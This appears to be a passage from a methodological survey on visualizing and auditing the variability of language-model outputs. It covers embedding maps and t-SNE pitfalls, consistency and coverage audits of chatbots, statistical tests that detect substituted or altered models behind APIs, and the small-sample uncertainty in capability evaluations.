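Seeing several outputs may still change how much people trust any one of them. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, had each participant inspect one response, ten plain responses and ten with similarities highlighted. According to Reif and colleagues, the study found that a single response encouraged undue trust, while several helped people understand that the model's output is probabilistic. However, people can become more cautious without learning which answers are common. Colors and graphs don't help people who use screen readers. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) develops ways to present the variation among image descriptions to them.

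### Maps of words and sentences

Another kind of display places similar items near each other on a flat map. In *Visual Comparison of Text Sequences Generated by Large Language Models*, Sevastjanova, Vogelbacher and colleagues (2023) reduced embeddings of 4,000 words to two dimensions, grouped nearby words into clusters, and labeled each cluster with a general category. An output sentence appears on the map as a line connecting its words. To compare two prompts, the tool arranges words around the edge of the map and separates words that both prompts produced from words that only one produced.

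One example used BLOOM, an open language model, to generate 30 completions for a prompt about a woman's task and 30 for a prompt about a man's. The woman's completions included "housework", while the man's included "earn" and "living". This fits a familiar stereotype, but some differences between sets this small are due to chance. If a word has a 5% chance of appearing in each completion of either prompt, it will appear in only one of the two sets about a third of the time.

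The map keeps the subject matter of the sentences but loses much of their grammar. BLOOM's completions of "A woman's job is to" and "A woman's job is not to" had many words in common, including "mother" and "wife". Only the full sentences showed that one set described being a mother and a wife, and the other being a wife but not a mother. The tool also groups sentences with a distance measure that ignores the direction of the lines between words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would count as identical.

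Sevastjanova and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the embeddings to two dimensions can make unrelated sentences look similar. They argue that any such error affects both prompts equally and will therefore become obvious in a comparison. But it can also hide a difference between the prompts. If the map wrongly places "housework" next to "engineering", and one prompt produces the first word and the other the second, their lines will look alike. A reader might notice the mistake from the word labels, but not from the shape of the map. Two visualization experts judged the map's quality by looking at it, and the evidence that the tool is useful comes from case studies rather than user tests.

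### How a flat map can create or hide clusters

Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, and a flat map can't preserve all the distances between them. For example, four outputs may all be equally different from each other, but at most three points on a flat map can be equally far apart. If the map places the fourth output in the middle of the other three, it looks like the typical output, although it is no closer to them than they are to each other. If the map arranges the four as two pairs, the reader sees two clusters that don't exist.

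A map can also hide real clusters. Suppose that answers to a question about housing recommend renting or buying, are formal or casual, and are short or long, which makes eight groups. A map that keeps only style and length shows four clusters, each mixing advice to rent with advice to buy. These four clusters are real, but the map hides the difference that matters most to someone who wants advice. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes this overlap of separate clusters as part of the "crowding problem".

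The most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbors and push other points away. This often separates real clusters well, but it can exaggerate weak ones. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) includes a plot that shows two clear clusters, although the points in the data are all nearly the same distance from each other. Another shows a shapeless blob, although the data consist of two easily separated clusters and one point placed deliberately to disrupt the map.

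The paper also proves that strongly separated data and data with almost no separation can produce exactly the same t-SNE picture, so clusters on the map don't prove that the data contain clusters. If the data do contain round, well-separated clusters, the map should show them, because earlier proofs that the paper cites show that t-SNE preserves such clusters. The picture also depends on the settings. *Cluster and then Embed* reports that a low value of t-SNE's early exaggeration setting gives more distinct clusters, while a high value emphasizes the connections between them. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) cites evidence that such choices can strongly affect how people interpret the picture.

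A reader should therefore ask for the distances in the original embedding, both within the map's clusters and between them. If the average distance is 0.98 within clusters and 1.00 between them, the gap on the map is almost entirely an effect of the method. A second check is nearest-neighbor recall, the share of each point's nearest neighbors in the original embedding that are still its nearest neighbors on the map. An output that keeps four of its ten nearest neighbors has a recall of 0.4. High recall means the map preserves local groups, but it may still exaggerate the gaps between them.

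Neither check replaces reading outputs from each cluster. For example, labels based on the texts themselves showed that the plot behind "time is a river" had one dominant metaphor rather than two.

### Maps of the images from one prompt

Image generators also produce an output distribution for each prompt, and maps of their images have the same problem. *CUPID* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2024) sampled 1,000 images per prompt from SDXL, a text-to-image model. It used a recognition model to find the objects in each image, then mapped each kind of object separately. On a map of couches, for example, each point is the couch from one image.

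Zhao and colleagues wanted crowded areas of the map to contain common kinds of couch and sparse areas to contain rare ones. They first gave each couch a soft count of the couches in all the images, in which couches that looked more like it counted more. They then placed the points so that crowding on the map matched these counts, and gave less weight to keeping neighbors together.

They compared this method with t-SNE on the chairs from one prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original density and the density on the map was 0.18 for t-SNE and 0.004 for their method. If they were computed with natural logarithms, those figures allow a total variation distance of up to 0.30 for t-SNE and up to 0.04 for the new method. The new method was expected to score better because it directly minimizes this divergence. Still, the t-SNE result shows that a crowded area on a t-SNE map isn't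 a reliable sign that something is common. Distances on the new map aren't reliable either, because many different arrangements of points have the same density.

One prompt asked for a living room with a brown leather couch and a green chair. The densest part of the couch map contained brown leather couches, and a less dense part contained green ones. The sparsest part contained images with no couch, where the recognition model had apparently detected one by mistake. A sparse area can therefore contain either rare outputs or detection errors, and the user has to look at the images to tell which.

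Separate maps also don't show which features occur together, so CUPID colors the points by pointwise mutual information. This is the logarithm of a ratio: how often two features occur together, divided by how often they would if they were independent. Suppose half the images have a green couch and a fifth have a green carpet. If the two were independent, 10% of the images would have both. If only 2% do, the score is ln(0.02/0.10), or about −1.6, and the negative score means the two occur together less often than if they were independent. Zhao and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they asked SDXL for a green couch and some images had a green carpet instead.

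CUPID maps objects, so it can't organize images by weather, mood or other qualities of a whole scene. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate it with examples they chose, which don't show whether other users would draw the right conclusions. They report that sampling more than 1,000 images changed little for the prompts they studied, but they expect the number needed to depend on the prompt. A kind of scene that never appears in 1,000 images could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%.

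## Audits of deployed systems for consistency and coverage

Outside auditors, like people who use a chatbot through its website, can't see token probabilities and seldom know the system prompt or the exact version of the model. They can only send requests and study the replies, but this is enough to check three things: whether a service gives compatible answers to the same request, which of the acceptable answers it ever gives, and whether it still runs the same model. A service can pass one check and fail another. For example, a chatbot that recommends the same party to every voter is consistent but has poor coverage, because it never recommends the others.

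### Legal questions asked twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from US appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into five paragraphs, changing the names and including the best arguments for both parties. They then asked three other models, through their APIs, which party should win, sending each question 20 times at temperature zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party.

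| Model | Unstable questions | Share of the 500 | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% (±2.7) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% (±4.3) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% (±4.4) | 46.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. Most of the instability was model-specific, since only 24 questions were unstable for all three models.

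These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current services. The share of unstable questions also depends on the number of runs. If a model gives the less common answer 5% of the time, all 20 runs will agree about 36% of the time, and the question will count as stable. *TESSA* (2026), a paper on a chatbot that advises small companies about the EU AI Act, reports that ordinary ChatGPT was stable on 98 of 100 scenarios, compared with Claude's 447 of 500. The two systems could still be equally consistent, because each *TESSA* scenario was run only three times. If every scenario had the same 0.67% chance of a deviating answer on each run, variation would appear in 2% of scenarios after three runs and in about 13% after 20.

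The chance that two runs disagree is a better measure, because it does not grow with the number of runs. If 14 answers favor one party and 6 the other, 84 of the 190 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 44%. For a split of 19 to 1, it is 10%.

Consistency also doesn't make an answer correct. Claude was by far the most consistent of the three models, but it agreed with the court about as often as GPT-4o did. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report a margin of error of ±0.98 points for these agreement rates and conclude that two models did slightly better than chance and one did worse. That margin treats all 10,000 calls to a model as independent. Since a model usually gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, the effective sample size is closer to the 500 questions than to the 10,000 calls, and the margin is closer to ±4 points. With that margin, none of the three models is clearly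 different from chance. The models agreed with each other on 70 to 79% of calls, so even agreement between models is weak evidence that they agree with the court.

### A month of live chats

An API call leaves out much of what a chatbot user encounters, such as the provider's system prompt and web search. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, therefore used the consumer chat pages of Mistral, Gemini and Claude, in five configurations. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, each configuration scored the long-term effect of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. Every run used a new temporary chat.

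Two runs on the same day gave an action scores with opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Two different configurations disagreed on the sign in 4.3% of cases. These rates are low partly because most actions had scores well away from zero. On expanded parole and asylum admissions, 54% of the scores were positive, 29% negative and 17% zero, so two scores picked at random have opposite signs about 31% of the time. A different list of actions could have produced a much higher average rate of disagreement.

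Scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the order of the 40 actions, which changed every day but was the same for both runs of a day. The same-day figures therefore leave out one ordinary source of variation. They also leave out refusals, because he repeated any run in which a chatbot refused to score or broke the required format. Each reply contained all 40 scores, so the 2,400 scores from each configuration came from 60 replies and were not independent.

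Other audits have found much less consistency. A 2024 audit by Makhortykh and colleagues, cited by Vasilyev, tested three chatbots on prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, replies in new chats differed in accuracy. Consistency also varies with the type of question, even within one document. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about the same paper in eight separate runs. The average similarity between runs was 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, and 0.75 for questions about the data and sources. Freer wording in the second group of answers may explain part of that gap.

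### Product recommendations

Lists of recommended products look far less stable. Rand Fishkin of the marketing research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers, collected 2,961 runs for a study published in early 2026. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI search repeated a set of brands less than 1% of the time, and repeated it in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. A news summary, *Study* (2026), adds that 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. That averages about 82 runs per prompt on each service.

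An exact match between lists is a strict test. Suppose ten brands each appear in 70% of answers, independently of one another. Two answers will both include or both omit a given brand with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and they will match on all ten with probability 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. So two lists may almost never match even when every brand has a stable chance of appearing.

Fishkin and O'Donnell reached a similar conclusion from their data and recommend tracking the share of runs that mention a brand instead of the brand's rank. This share should still be reported with an interval. If a brand appears in 56 of 80 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 79%, so a rise from 70 to 75% the following month would be weak evidence of a real change. The study is not peer-reviewed, and companies that sell this kind of tracking have an interest in the result. Differences between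 the volunteers' accounts may also have added to the variation. According to Search Engine Land, Fishkin left some questions open, including whether APIs behave like real users.

### Checking answers against a reference list

The share of runs that mention a brand shows what a service recommends, but not which good products it leaves out. To find those products, the auditor needs a list of acceptable answers from a source other than the model. The estimate of missing mass gives only the total probability of unseen answers, without identifying them.

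Before reading the outputs, the auditor should fix the list and a rule for what counts as a match. For example, a party could count as covered if the chatbot names it anywhere, or only if the chatbot recommends it first. The auditor then counts how often each item on the list appears and separately records answers that aren't on the list, since these may be errors or items the list is missing.

The Dutch data protection authority audited four chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, by comparing them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match voters to parties (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

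That figure doesn't show bias by itself, because it depends on which voters the authority simulated. If the simulated voters matched 15 parties equally often, the two parties should have come first in 13% of cases, but if most of them held views close to those of the two parties, 56% could be correct. The omissions are stronger evidence, because BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never appeared even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

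If an auditor writes 40 voter profiles that should lead to a certain party and the chatbot never recommends it, the true recommendation rate for such voters could still be as high as about 3/40, or 7.5%, at 95% confidence. An auditor who repeats this check for 15 parties is more likely to get at least one limit wrong. To be 95% sure of all 15 limits at once, the auditor should use about 5.7/n instead of 3/n, where n is the number of profiles per party, which raises the limit to 14%. Forty different profiles are also better than four profiles repeated ten times, because a chatbot may treat an unusual profile the same way every time.

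An audit can miss an omission if its list is incomplete. The authority later repeated the exercise for municipal elections with ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok. NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections* reports that the chatbots systematically overlooked local parties. An auditor who had reused the list of national parties would have missed this.

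University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes how Danish researchers found a similar preference for some parties using a candidate test from the 2022 general election. Elections suit this method because the ballot already lists the options. Nobody publishes an official list of reasonable views on assisted dying, so an auditor would have to write one and defend every inclusion. Auditors also need to justify giving every item equal weight, which is easier for parties on a ballot than for items on most other lists.

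### Testing whether the model is the same

Companies that sell access to a model can change it without telling their customers. They may quantize it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, or replace it with a cheaper model. A single reply can't reveal the change, because either model could have written it. A two-sample test compares many outputs from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model to check whether both sets could come from the same output distribution.

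Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the approach on which most later work builds. Their best test counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character, and averages the counts over pairs of replies to the same prompt:

distance = match within the reference + match within the service − 2 × match between the two

For example, the reference might answer "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, while the service answers "heads" 90% of the time and "tails" 10%. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.5, two service answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be 0 if the distributions were equal.

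With real samples, the estimated distance is rarely exactly 0, even for identical models. An auditor can judge it by shuffling the labels "reference" and "service" among the replies many times and recomputing the distance each time. If 1% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each side, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is the address at which a company offers a particular model. They flagged 11, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. All of Together AI's endpoints passed; the researchers disclose that one of them co-founded the company.

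A failed test shows that the distribution has changed, but not why. In one example, three replies from Perplexity's endpoint continue a book reference with the same publisher and year, while three from the original weights all differ. Perplexity could have quantized the model, but a lower temperature would also make replies more alike.

The test can also miss large differences, because it compares positions one at a time. Suppose the reference outputs AA or BB with equal probability, and the service outputs AB or BA with equal probability. The two have no outputs in common, so their total variation distance is 1. But each position is A half the time in both, so the test computes a distance of 0.

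#### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a tenth of the replies come from the substitute, the distance above is a hundredth of what full replacement would give, because it is proportional to the square of the substitute's share. Detection is harder still because honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, and a fair test should tolerate these differences.

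*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's model with a trusted copy, using only one reply per prompt from the service. The auditor generates many replies to the same prompt with the copy, scores every reply by how highly the copy ranks its tokens, and finds where the service's reply falls among the others. If the models are the same, these positions should spread evenly from lowest to highest over many prompts. The auditor needs the model's weights, or at least its token scores, as *DiFR* (2025) points out.

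*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. For each reply, it adds up the surprisal of the tokens (−ln of their probabilities), subtracts the total that the model's own text would have on average, and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Suppose a reply has 30 tokens and the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at every step. The expected total negative log-probability is 18.4 nats, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A reply with 19 As, 4 Bs and 7 Cs has a total of 32.8, so its z-score is 3.3. Before counting such replies, the method chooses the temperature at which the z-scores of the whole batch are centered on 0. This removes differences that affect every reply, such as a provider's higher temperature.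 The method then flags the endpoint if more replies have z-scores above 3 than the claimed model would produce under a range of legitimate settings.

With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, the method's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. With default settings and long replies, and the older Qwen3.6-27B as the substitute, its power was 0.69 when one provider supplied the substitute's replies, but it never detected the substitution when those replies came from the developer's own platform.

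The older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the same comparison. This doesn't contradict the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report, because they compared wholly altered models with a reference at the same settings. TokenRhythm also adapted the older tests itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

#### Resellers of closed models

These tests work best for open models, because the auditor can run a trusted copy. For closed models, the official API has to serve as the reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used official APIs to check "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that don't disclose where their answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and audited three of them, with eight models each.

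They used a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, this was not the model the reseller claimed to offer. For example, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled test, the program wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so false alarms alone probably can't explain the 11 mismatches. In the same test, the program missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing missed 19%.

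A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same service. All three resellers passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but accuracy on medical exam questions was about 84% through Google's API and 37% through the resellers. The resellers may have used the right model with different settings or faulty software, or used different models on different days.

### Changes behind the same name

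An auditor can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Vasilyev's daily scores revealed three changes in one month that left little or no trace in the chat pages.

Mistral moved his account to a new version of its service on September 27. The main visible sign was that "incognito mode" became "Temporary chat". The average comment on presidential actions grew from 31 to 90 characters, average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the difference between Mistral's scores and the other models' average fell by 40%. Pooling the whole month's data would mix the two versions and describe a system that no user had used.

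Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were longer, and it described the reforms in a second set of questions as less contested. Vasilyev tested these differences by comparing the six days with every other way of choosing six days from 29. This test treats the days as interchangeable, but all six fell within one week, so a slow drift could also have produced a small p-value. September 22 provides better evidence because it fell in the middle of that week, and on that day Sonnet again gave January and both measures returned to normal.

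Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores (zeros) on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The share of zeros, normally at most 2.5%, rose to 8% in one configuration and 14% in the other. The cause is unknown. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, but most of what a provider can change does not appear in a published prompt.

Hidden system prompts also limit what an identity test can show. *API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate some of them as a legitimate choice by the provider, so it could pass a service that runs the same model but has a different output distribution because hidden instructions changed its advice.

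An auditor of a personalized system has to choose between fresh temporary chats and volunteers' own accounts. Fresh chats, like Vasilyev's, keep earlier conversations from influencing the answers, but many people use accounts with a long history. Volunteers' accounts are closer to normal use, but with one run per account, the auditor can't tell whether two answers differ because of the accounts or because of chance. Several runs from each account would separate the two, just as repeated runs of each wording separate the effect of wording from chance.

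### Three successes in ten

An audit needs enough runs even when the model is correctly identified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

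For small counts, the Wilson interval is a good way to express the uncertainty. If p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Wilson's formula gives an interval of 11 to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and 31 to 83% for 6 in 10. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no successes. For 0 in 10, it gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's gives 0 to 28%.

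The success rate may have doubled, but these counts alone are weak evidence that it rose. If both checkpoints had the same rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60% would require about 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. The average number of completed steps also uses more of the data than a count of full successes, which records an attempt that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 as the same failure.

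The shared name also caused confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some people judged Mythos Preview to be no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen benchmark results for the earlier version. They may have been right about that version.

### What to record

If an auditor keeps the following record, someone else can repeat the audit or work out why a second audit gave a different result.

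| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Service, access route, model name and checkpoint | Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name |
| Settings, system prompt, search tools and state of the account | Each can change the output distribution, and a chat page may differ from an API |
| Date and time of every run | Mistral's answers changed on September 27 |
| Exact wordings and the order of items | A new order of the 40 actions probably changed Vasilyev's scores |
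| Runs per wording, including refusals and retries | Stability over three runs is weaker evidence than stability over twenty |
| Grouping rule or reference list, with its error rate | A list of national parties can't reveal missing local ones |
| Counts and intervals, and the unit that was resampled | Twenty answers to one legal question are not twenty legal questions |

For services that search for documents before answering, the record must also include the version of the document collection. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) proposes an audit for updates to such a collection. The auditor chooses the questions without looking at the outcomes, names the old and new versions, and fixes the prompt and every available setting before comparing the answers.

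The paper also sets a good example for reporting a grouping rule. Two judge models from different companies classified pairs of answers as the same or different in meaning, and agreed on 1,340 of 1,400 pairs, or 95.7%. The 95% interval, 91.9 to 98.9%, is based on resampling the 50 questions rather than the 1,400 pairs, because pairs of answers to the same question tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge.

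Someone auditing a system through a chat page usually can't find out the temperature or the full system prompt, and should enter "unknown" for these instead of copying defaults from the API documentation.
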